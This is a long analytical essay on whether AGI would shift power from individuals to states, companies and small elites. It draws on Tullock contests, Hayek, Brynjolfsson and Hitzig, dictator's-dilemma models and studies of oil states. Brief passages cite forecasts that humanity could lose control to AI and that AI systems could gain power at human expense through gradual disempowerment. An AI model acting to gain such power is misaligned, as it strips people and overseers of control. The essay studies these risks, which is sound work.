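# Does AGI strengthen centralised institutions more than individuals?

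## What does it mean for AI to strengthen institutions more than individuals?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Many writers, including the heads of companies trying to build it, have warned that AGI would increase the power of institutions more than that of individuals. An institution here is an organisation, such as a state, a bank or a large company, that acts through offices, rules and records and outlasts its members. The warning applies even if AI systems do exactly what their operators want, because it is about who those operators will be and what they will be able to do to everyone else.

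"Power" can mean "power to" or "power over". "Power to" is the ability to produce an effect, such as drafting a contract, diagnosing an illness or writing a program. "Power over" is the ability to make another party do something or stop them from doing it. AI can increase everyone's "power to" at the same time, but between any two parties, one side's gain in "power over" is the other's loss.

The claim is that institutions will gain power relative to individuals as AI does more cognitive work. When the two conflict, institutions will find it easier to get their way and individuals will find it harder, even if both can do far more than before. This could be true even if nearly everyone were richer, healthier and better advised than today.

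### A tenant and a landlord with AI lawyers

Suppose a landlord hires a solicitor to evict a tenant, who writes her own letters. The landlord then has ten units of competent legal work to the tenant's one. A simple rule from the economics of contests, going back to Gordon Tullock, sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. The tenant's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

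Now both sides get an AI lawyer. The tenant's produces 100 units of legal work. The landlord can pay for a thousand times more computation, so his produces 100,000. The tenant's "power to" has grown a hundredfold, and she may have better advice than she could have afforded before, but her chance of winning is 100/(100 + 100,000), or about one in a thousand.

That result depends on an assumption in the rule, namely that every extra unit of legal work counts as much as the one before. An ordinary eviction probably does not work like that. The lease has only so many clauses and the law only so many defences, and at some point more computation finds nothing new. If 100 units exhaust the case, the landlord's other 99,900 buy nothing, the two sides argue equally well, and the tenant's chance rises from 9% to 50%. The thousandfold gap in spending is the same in both versions. What differs is whether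 the contest has a ceiling that the weaker party can reach. (The numbers are invented, but real disputes turn on the same point.)

The landlord and tenant also deal with each other outside the courtroom. The landlord writes the lease, screens applicants and decides whether to renew, and when he uses computation for these tasks, the tenant's lawyer is not there to oppose him. But the tenant's AI may find her a better flat across town, and then she has less need to win in court. A gain in "power to" can therefore become a gain in relative power when it gives the weaker party a way to leave.

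*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a remedy for this kind of imbalance when the stronger party is the state. It suggests that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. The rule would not obviously give a citizen as much use of that AI as the state has, and it would not cover disputes with a private landlord. Unequal access to AI is thus one way institutions could gain power over individuals, though the landlord would still control the lease even if access were equal.

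### Four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power over people in *The Sources of Social Power* (first volume 1986). Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from control over production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from the state's ability to make and enforce rules across a territory. People with one kind of power often use it to gain another, as when a rich person funds a political party. But one kind does not always bring the others. A senior police official, for example, may have no fortune and no public following.

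The division is useful because AI affects each source of power in a different way. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists the tools that he thinks would most help an autocracy, and they fit Mann's scheme closely. Autonomous weapons contribute to military power, propaganda to ideological power, and surveillance to the state's ability to enforce its rules. Strategic advice from AI would make all of these more effective. He discusses economic power separately, in terms of who owns the wealth and whether anyone still needs the population's work.

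A gain in one source of power does not necessarily offset a loss in another. In the June essay, Amodei also predicts that AI will let single individuals build billion-dollar companies. The owner of such a company would have economic power that no individual could have built alone before, but would still be one citizen facing the police and the army, however they had changed.

### Orwell, Thiel, Harari and the optimists

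The idea that a technology can favour rulers or the ruled is older than the computer. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that the most important question about the bomb was how hard it is to make, and complained that the press had said little about it. He thought despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to produce, like tanks, battleships and bombers, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple, like muskets, rifles and hand-grenades. "A complex weapon makes the strong stronger," he wrote. He expected exceptions, and thought a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody has an answer to it.

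Orwell predicted from this that two or three super-states would emerge, each unconquerable and able to hold down its own population more or less indefinitely. The forecast has held up poorly. The European empires broke up within a few decades, and the Soviet Union, which had the bomb, dissolved in 1991. Evidently the cost of the dominant weapon does not by itself determine how concentrated power becomes.

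His question is still worth asking about AI, but it has two answers. Only a few companies and states can afford the data centres needed to train a leading model, while using the finished model can cost very little. AI is something like a battleship to build and a rifle to use, which is one reason intelligent people disagree about whom it favours.

In January 2018, Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, put the contrast between centralising and decentralising technology into a slogan. He told a Stanford audience that "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist", according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). Cryptocurrencies work without a central bank, whereas AI, as people then understood it, depended on large collections of data. In a later talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel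 at COSM* (2021), Thiel gave centralisation as his reason for the label, but said the trend might reverse towards decentralisation and privacy.

Later in 2018, the historian Yuval Noah Harari explained how AI could concentrate power in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018). He described democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing information. In his account, dictatorships lost in the twentieth century partly because no central office could process all the information it gathered, and machine learning may remove that handicap. He also argued that people who lose their economic value may go on to lose their political power. He thought AI would probably always obey its human masters, and feared it would therefore help those who are already powerful. His present-day example was the West Bank, where, he wrote, Israeli surveillance lets surprisingly few soldiers control roughly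 2.5 million Palestinians.

Harari's argument is mostly about what could happen. In remarks published by National Geographic, he called it overly optimistic to think that a law of nature makes distributed systems outperform centralised ones, but he did not claim that such a law favours centralised systems either. His 2018 essay, reprinted in Democracy Digest's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, ends with a call to look for ways to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralised processing, advice that makes sense only if the outcome is still open.

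The opposite tradition, which sees computers as strengthening individuals, was more popular in the computer industry for much of the late twentieth century. Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984 with an advertisement in which a runner smashes a screen showing a Big Brother figure. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published a declaration telling governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a gentler version of this view. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI with electricity, which reached a rural American town unevenly at first in the 1920s and changed daily life as access spread.

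The optimists were largely right about "power to". A person with a laptop can now publish to the world, search a library larger than any university's and sell to strangers abroad. The optimists were much less accurate about "power over". China's government filters the internet that its citizens see, and a handful of companies run the services on which most people speak and trade. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, conceded at the Stanford event that authoritarian regimes had learned over time to "game" the technology, though he still expected creative people to find ways round them. Harari was harsher, saying that the internet's early admirers had sold it as a cure for centralised systems and that it was now poised to make central authority stronger than ever. Orwell had made the same complaint about the radio and the aeroplane. These are observers' judgements, not measurements, but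 they give a reason to distrust any forecast that infers political freedom directly from personal capability.

### What Amodei and Altman say

Amodei's January essay contains the fullest statement of the claim by the head of an AI company. He writes that present-day autocracies need humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be, which an autocracy with AI would not face. The Chinese Communist Party worries him most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He thinks AI companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but could influence the huge numbers of users they reach every day.

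He also answers the objection that rivals will hold one another in check. Defence against AI needs comparable AI, so a balance between great powers is possible, but it would only protect states from each other. Each state could still repress its own people, who have no powerful AI of their own. This matters for the whole debate because evidence that several institutions share power is often taken as evidence that individuals are safe.

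Amodei holds that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population, and that the social contract may stop working if that need disappears. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US output, a share that would be $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion at the time of writing. The comparison shows how concentrated wealth already is, but Amodei says most of AI's economic effect is still to come, so it doesn't show that AI concentrates wealth.

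In the same essay, Amodei also warns at length about the opposite danger, that AI could empower individuals. Few people have both the skill and the motive to release a plague, because those with the skill usually have too much to lose. AI could give the skill to people who have the motive. He thinks individuals would gain a terrible capacity to destroy, but he still worries more about large, established actors.

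In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), writes that either a handful of companies will hold power through superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or people will hold power in a decentralised way. OpenAI aims for the second outcome by putting general AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* observes that he left out another possibility, a market of many competing providers. This omission matters because wide access increases users' power to do things, but the company that runs the model keeps the decision rights over it, the authority to set its terms, price and limits. Altman adds that democratic processes, and not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI, but he does not describe those processes.

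In posts on X on 14 September 2026, Sam Altman named two ways AI could go very wrong: humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become too concentrated. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* quotes him as saying the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to press a worldview on everyone else. He wrote that a single country or lab could also gain too much power. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports the posts alongside a remark made the day before by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who supported slowing AI development as long as the mechanism was not controlled by a handful of entities.

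Altman's later proposal, of 30 November, deals mainly with the other danger, that people could lose control to AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, so that people stay in control. Such limits would not determine which people have that control.

Amodei and Altman both have a stake in this question. Anthropic sells AI to governments, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* points out, and Amodei wants democracies to arm themselves with AI. Altman's remedy, access for everyone, is also what OpenAI sells. They deserve some credit for naming companies like their own as a danger, but these are still forecasts, even if from well-placed people, and the claim needs other evidence.

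### Three versions of the claim

Orwell, Harari and the two chief executives describe three different changes: states gain power over citizens, companies gain power over their customers and workers, or a few people gain power over the institutions they lead. In the third case, the institution itself loses power. An army constrains its commander when its officers can refuse an order. Amodei fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. That army would be a tool rather than an institution, because nobody in it could refuse.

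All three concentrate power by shifting control over important decisions to fewer people, who answer to fewer others. This definition doesn't settle how large the shift must be to count as extreme. Reducing one form of concentration can also increase another. A government that takes control of AI companies may protect their customers while gaining power over citizens. In his June essay, Amodei cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured states or came to resemble them, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

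Because the versions differ, so do the observations that would support or undermine them.

| Version | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| States gain over citizens | Governments that adopt AI stop more protests and enforce more rules with fewer officials, while citizens overturn fewer decisions | Citizens with AI win more appeals and claims, and officials find it harder to hide misconduct |
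| Companies gain over customers and workers | Workers' share of income falls fastest where AI does most of the work; customers find it harder to switch or to contest a charge | Small firms with AI take business from large ones; customers' AI agents push prices down; workers win better terms |
| A few people gain over the institutions they lead | Leaders push through contested orders with smaller staffs, and can dismiss those who object without losing output | Courts, boards and legislatures keep blocking leaders, and a refusal by staff still stops an order |

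Some of the most common statistics don't show whether AI strengthens institutions more than individuals. The number of people who use AI measures "power to". An institution's spending on AI measures effort, and the eviction case shows that there can be a limit to what effort achieves. Long-running trends such as the growth of large fortunes began before AI mattered much, so they are evidence of AI's effect only if they speed up where AI is heavily used and not elsewhere. The most informative records are of conflicts in which both sides have AI. For tenants and landlords, they would show who wins in court and what happens to rents, lease terms and renewals in cases that never reach court.

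## Can AI give a central authority the knowledge that used to be spread among many people?

Harari's claim that machine learning could remove the old handicap of dictatorships depends on what that handicap was. The best-known account is by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about economic planning. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never get that information.

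Hayek accepted that a committee of experts might be the best keeper of scientific knowledge. His argument was about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, whose skill is going to waste, or which ship is about to sail half empty. A shipper who fills that ship earns a living from a temporary fact that few others know. Statistics cannot give a central authority such facts, because statisticians lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the shipper needs to know those differences. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot put it into words. Hayek concluded that the decision has to stay with the "man on the spot".

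Hayek thought the man on the spot could learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never learn why. A central planner with AI would therefore have to collect what people on the spot know and then use it better than the price system already does.

### A headquarters and its café managers

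Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask whether Hayek's conclusion still holds if AI can do all human cognitive work. Their model uses a theory of the firm in which the owner of an asset makes any decisions about it that the contract leaves open. For example, in a franchise with a headquarters and two cafés, each with a local manager, the three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they bargain over the money they earn.

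Each party's share depends on what it would add to every group it could join, including a group of one. This rule is known as the Shapley value. If the manager owns her café, she can keep trading on her own, so her knowledge of the neighbourhood gets her a larger share. If headquarters owns it, she can't, so she has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

Which arrangement produces more depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when she and headquarters have both cafés to work with instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction (from 0 to 1) of her effort's value that she could realise with her own café and no headquarters.

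Let v be the value of a little extra effort when a manager, headquarters and one café work together. Under the Shapley rule, the manager receives λv/6 for that effort with central ownership and v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her café, plus a term that is the same in both cases. Her incentive is therefore stronger with central ownership when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés as when the managers do, so central ownership produces more in total above that threshold. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

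Hayek's problem arises when a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, the other café adds nothing, so the coordination gain disappears. Central ownership then weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening those of headquarters, so the managers should own the cafés, however large λ might otherwise have been.

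AI could change this by making the knowledge movable. It can digitise old records, learn an expert's habits from recordings of her work, and find patterns that no person had noticed. In an example from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, a local shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but machine learning on sales data can now give the advantage to Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the test λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

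Headquarters also has to make sense of what it receives. Suppose there are N cafés and it can process information about only K of them, so that it gets the coordination gain only on those K. If the managers are alike, central ownership produces more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 6.2 if headquarters can process information from two cafés, 2.5 if it can process five and 1.24 if it can process all ten. Coordination would have to make a manager's effort more than six times as valuable if headquarters can process only two cafés, which few businesses could hope for, but only about a quarter more valuable if it can process all ten. AI raises K because a model can take in hundreds or thousands of pages at once and look up the rest.

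AI might also help the managers do without headquarters, which would raise α. In the ten-café example, raising α from 0.2 to 1 lifts the threshold from 1.24 to only 2.2, so a large increase in K would outweigh it. Whether either threshold matters in practice depends on λ, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate for any industry.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still produce more when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' effort matters far more than the managers' effort.

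A bigger limitation for studying power is that the model is about efficient ownership. Its parties agree at the start on who will own what, but citizens aren't asked to make such an agreement with their government. The model also excludes deals between managers that leave out headquarters, so it has no equivalent of Hayek's tin users, who coordinate through a price without anyone directing them. But it does show how a more efficient arrangement can leave someone with less power. A manager who gives up her café loses her fallback, and with it some bargaining power, even when the franchise as a whole earns more.

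### Cookies, Walmart and retail concentration

Some firms centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart linked its stores to its Bentonville headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff came to decide which items each store would stock and how many.

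Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures on American retailing, where businesses with a single shop fell from roughly half of sales and employment in 1977 to a third in 2007. The four largest retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson's earlier work with other colleagues found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. The economist James Bessen found that big investments in software tend to come before gains in market share.

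Nearly all of this evidence concerns tills, databases and satellite links. It supports the general mechanism, because easier access to information did let some headquarters take over decisions, but it cannot show how much AI adds. Retailing is also a favourable case, since a till records every sale of a standard product. Rising concentration shows that large firms have gained customers, but their local managers may have kept their discretion. Cheap finance may also have contributed to concentration. Acquisitions by companies that private-equity firms already owned grew from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

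There is little evidence from AI itself. In Project Vend, Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop, and the shop failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave future research to test directly whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise authority, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated or give local managers less autonomy.

In workshop slides with the same title as the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) list start-ups built around AI as another sign of centralisation. Their example is Gamma, where a product manager who needed better analytics built a tool himself instead of filing a request with a data team. This looks more like decentralisation, at least inside the firm. The example is one company's account of itself, but it shows that AI can also bring central expertise to the person on the spot.

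### What could keep decisions local

Some knowledge may be hard to codify. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines in many settings, and AI trained on past data can fail in rare cases. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept this but reply that the objection "fights the premise" of a workshop on transformative AI. That is a fair reply about rare cases, since AGI as usually defined would handle most of them. It is less convincing for facts that nobody has recorded. A person or a sensor has to be in the shop to detect an odd noise from the freezer, and installing sensors everywhere costs money. Customers' tastes are even harder to record, because people may not know what they want until they see it.

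Distance is a more durable obstacle. A trading program or a drone may need to react within milliseconds, and a Mars rover has to steer around rocks without waiting for instructions from Earth. Some computation will therefore happen locally, but this does much less to protect local power. Mission control still chooses where the rover goes. Headquarters can likewise put a copy of the same AI in every café and let each copy decide on the spot, under rules that headquarters wrote and can change overnight.

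Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider an economy in which many AI agents make decisions. They doubt it would stay decentralised, partly because recent studies found that a single strong agent often outperforms a team of agents. But those studies compared ways of organising software for a task, so they give little evidence on whether many owners would do better than one. A single owner can run a team of agents, and separate owners can each run a single agent.

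Law and public preference may be the most important limits on centralisation. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and people may insist on a human judge or pilot even when a machine would do the job just as well. These limits need not weaken as AI improves. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated firms can lobby for different laws, and when the central authority is the state, it writes the laws.

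They add that local decisions are especially valuable in turbulent periods. Hayek would have agreed, as he thought economic problems arise only because things change. The arrival of AGI would itself be turbulent, so central authorities might make serious mistakes just as central control became technically possible.

The model treats knowledge as something that either can or cannot be moved to headquarters, and it leaves out one other obstacle: people lie or withhold what they know. A café manager has good reason to keep her knowledge to herself if she suspects the company will use it to run the café without her. The risks of telling the truth can be much greater in a dictatorship.

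### What frightened people tell a ruler

A dictator can command praise but cannot tell how much of it is sincere. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 2012), a chapter from a book first published in 1998, gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so his power keeps him from knowing how much danger he is in. Wintrobe concluded that a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid.

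The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu learned this in December 1989, when he addressed a crowd from a balcony in Bucharest. His own officials had assembled the crowd, but it jeered him, and video of the event shows his shock. He was executed four days later.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn the problem into a simple model. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the ruler is popular, and then a crowd cheers him. A popular ruler always gets cheers. If fear is mild and an unpopular ruler would get them only 10% of the time, the chance that this one is popular rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 81%. If fear is so strong that an unpopular ruler would get them 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, and the cheering has told him almost nothing. (The percentages here are only for illustration.)

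But the model does not support Wintrobe's conclusion in every case. A very repressive ruler can safely remain ignorant of what people think, because his security forces are already in place and he can easily send them out whenever he has doubts. The danger is greatest at moderate levels of repression, where a ruler may gamble that the cheering is real while his opponents gamble that it is not. Gehlbach and colleagues do not discuss AI, but their model implies that if AI made repression easier without giving a ruler new information, he could become more secure while remaining just as ignorant.

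### When AI learns from what people dare to say

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI could make a ruler's ignorance worse. Suppose officials exaggerate the harvest because their promotions depend on it. A model trained on their reports recommends higher quotas, officials who cannot meet the quotas exaggerate more, and the next model is trained on those reports. Democracies also train biased systems on bad data, but they have journalists, courts and opposition parties who can point out the errors, whereas fewer people in a dictatorship can safely do so.

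Farrell co-wrote the argument as a direct reply to Harari. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he described its main points as "plausibility claims" and pointed to stronger evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in political science.

Yang studied 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to score posts for political sensitivity. He found that self-censorship had damaged the data such models learn from. People had avoided politically risky language for so long that a model had few examples of what they might write in a crisis. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved the model, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved it considerably.

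This supports the argument that fear spoils a ruler's data, but it also shows a partial workaround. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), a later article by Yang and a co-author, warns that data from democracies can improve the AI that authoritarian states use for repression. This workaround is probably easier now, because engineers can start with a general language model already trained on a great deal of uncensored text. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still describes the data problem as an inherent limit of AI censorship. Chinese speakers abroad do not share all the grievances of people in China, and they may express the ones they share differently.

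### What better AI would fix

Better AI would largely solve the problem of having too much information to read. A twentieth-century ministry could not read every report it received, but an AGI could read them all, compare them and find contradictions. Harari had this handicap in mind, and his argument is strong on this point.

Lying officials are a harder problem, but AI should help catch some of them by checking their reports against other data. A governor who invents a harvest would struggle to fake the matching satellite images, grain shipments and electricity use. But officials also control many of the central government's tools. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) cites the case and adds that officials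 hide or inflate figures according to what their superiors want to see. A false figure may also be more convincing when it comes from a computer than when it comes from an official known for flattery.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and argue that the perfect police state is mathematically impossible because real threats to a regime are so rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. They say no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

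The arithmetic is right for a single scan, but a government can investigate the flagged people further. If a second check is also 99% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 100 innocent people will still be flagged, and a third check will leave about one. There are too few human investigators to examine 10,000 people closely, but AGI might be able to do it. The strongest part of the objection is that the mistakes may be related. If every check relies on data from people who have learnt what to hide, further checks will give the same wrong answers.

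Private opinion remains difficult to learn for a similar reason. AI can infer a good deal about it from what people buy, read and search for, and surveillance could record much of this. But people change their behaviour when they learn what the state is watching, just as they learnt what not to say in public. Some of what a ruler most wants to know also depends on decisions people have not yet made. Many of those who jeered Ceauşescu may not have known that morning that they would, because it depended on whether others jeered first.

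The ruler can also cause the problem himself. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper on "degenerate autocracy", describes a cycle in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for the ruler, so he chooses advisers for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. AI could break that cycle by giving him a competent adviser with no ambitions of its own, but he would still have to want the truth. If he punishes people who bring bad news, the engineers who train his AI will have good reason to make it withhold bad news too.

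## Do people keep political leverage when their work is no longer needed?

Even a ruler with perfect information needs other people to grow the food, run the power stations and earn the income he taxes. This gives those people leverage, because they can win concessions by threatening to stop. When Harari warns that people who lose their economic value may then lose their political power, he assumes that their leverage disappears once they are no longer needed.

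Later writers argue that people have leverage because states and firms depend on their work, taxes and skills. If AI does the work instead, this dependence ends and the leverage shrinks, even if nobody planned it.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations take care of people because people bring them money and can affect whether they stay in power. A state that lives on taxes earns more when its citizens are productive, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Silicon Valley firms have served free meals and done their engineers' laundry to stop them leaving for a competitor. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for states and firms losing their reason to invest in people once their income comes from AI.

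In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states historically needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to fund public education and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in schooling under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. Citizens therefore influence a state both openly, by voting, and indirectly, because it cannot function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the indirect influence may matter more, and that people overlook it "because we have never seen its absence".

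Political rights are less closely tied to a state's dependence on its people than these examples suggest. The Soviet Union needed almost everyone's work, and even prosecuted people who refused to work, yet its citizens could not vote their rulers out. India gave every adult the vote in its 1950 constitution, when only a tiny minority of Indians paid income tax. A state that needs workers has more to lose by mistreating them, but workers also have to be able to organise to use that leverage, and a government can have other reasons to grant them rights.

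### What a strike costs the state

As an invented example, suppose taxes on work bring in 85% of a state's revenue. If people withhold a tenth of all work, the state loses 8.5% of its revenue. Now suppose AI takes over most jobs, and taxes on work bring in only 20%. If people withhold a tenth of the remaining work, the state loses 2%. They would have to withhold 42.5% of it to cause the same loss as before.

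This calculation assumes that nobody else does the strikers' work. If AI can take over their jobs at short notice, production continues and the state can tax the employer's profits instead of the strikers' wages. People could therefore lose much of their leverage before they lose their jobs, as soon as their employer can credibly replace them.

A small group can have far more leverage than its share of tax revenue suggests. Iran's oil workers were a small part of the workforce, but their strikes in late 1978 cut off much of the state's income and helped bring down the Shah. If AI and robots do nearly everything except a few essential tasks, the people who do those tasks may have a great deal of leverage while they are still needed, but most other people would have much less.

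Whoever pays the other 80% of the state's revenue also gains leverage. If AI companies pay it, and one company pays a quarter of their share, that company can threaten to move abroad and deprive the state of a fifth of its revenue. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects income-tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would then have to "strike a deal" with the AI sector, which would gain a say in what the state pays for. In that case, both the state and its citizens could lose leverage.

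### Who would have the power instead?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that the state will still be able to afford schools and benefits but will have less reason to provide them, because more of its revenue will come from AI companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The two expect this share to grow as AI companies do, until state budgets look more like those of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, or Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%.

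Carvalho describes a state that may not be able to afford to support people whose work is no longer needed. Today, a rich family that owns a car factory sells cars, buys food and hires cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes these transactions. With advanced robots, the family could use the factory to make machines that farm its land and run its house, leaving no sales or wages to tax. The family would need hardly anyone, whereas even a feudal lord needed peasants, a blacksmith and a steward.

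Such a household would still need land, energy, metals and chips, and a determined state could tax the land. Carvalho presents the scenario as a tail risk, meaning a very bad outcome that may be unlikely, and gives a verbal argument without estimating its probability. He also points out that if AGI were cheap and many companies offered it, AI companies would have less power, but people who already had capital and connections could still do without everyone else's work.

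Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, even if nobody wants this to happen. They call this gradual disempowerment. A state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Its politicians would still win elections, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. Citizens and politicians might both lose influence over decisions without any one person gaining it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider outcomes in which AI systems gain power at human expense.

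Another version of the argument is that AGI would let money buy talent that it cannot reliably buy today. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. Very talented people are hard to find, and many will not work for whoever pays the most. But anyone with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of an AI as good as the best engineer. Newcomers without capital would then lose one of their few ways of overtaking the rich. This could happen even if the state gave everyone a generous income.

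### What happened in states that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from a natural resource rather than its citizens' work. These states are the closest thing to a historical test of the argument, because a government with oil wells can fund itself without a productive population. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. In 2024, about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

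*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman is one of the best counterexamples. Its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and was also ruled by one autocrat for decades, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

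Drago and Laine quote this comparison of the two countries from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by the threats that rulers face. An oil-rich ruler who fears a revolt has a reason to share the money. Drago and Laine reply that he can stop sharing it once the danger passes, and that AI surveillance and drones may remove the danger altogether. Oman's sultan provided hospitals without giving Omanis the power to replace him, so studies of oil and democracy are more relevant to political leverage than studies of oil and welfare.

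Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared the democracy scores of 113 states from 1971 to 1997, on a scale from 0 to 10, with their fuel exports as a share of the economy five years earlier. After allowing for income, religion, past regime and other factors, he found that scores were 0.49 points lower when oil reliance was one standard deviation higher. For a state as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait, the estimated loss was 1.5 points.

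Two of Ross's other results bear on whether a need for workers explains the pattern. Exports of food and other crops did not have the same effect as oil. The argument predicts this, because farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and most of the income goes to private growers. Ross also tested whether oil made states less democratic by letting them tax people less. Allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Lower taxes may therefore explain part of the effect, but they leave much of it unexplained.

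The study's main weakness is that oil states differ from other states in many ways. A country with a long autocratic history might remain autocratic with or without oil. In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used a method that compares each country only with itself at other times.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their objection on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used much longer country histories, some going back to the nineteenth century, to test whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil, gas and minerals. They measured reliance partly by the share of government revenue that came from these resources. They also compared resource-rich countries with estimates of how those countries would have developed without them. They found no general move towards authoritarianism,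 and in many of their tests more reliance on resources went with more democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, also found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and rights.

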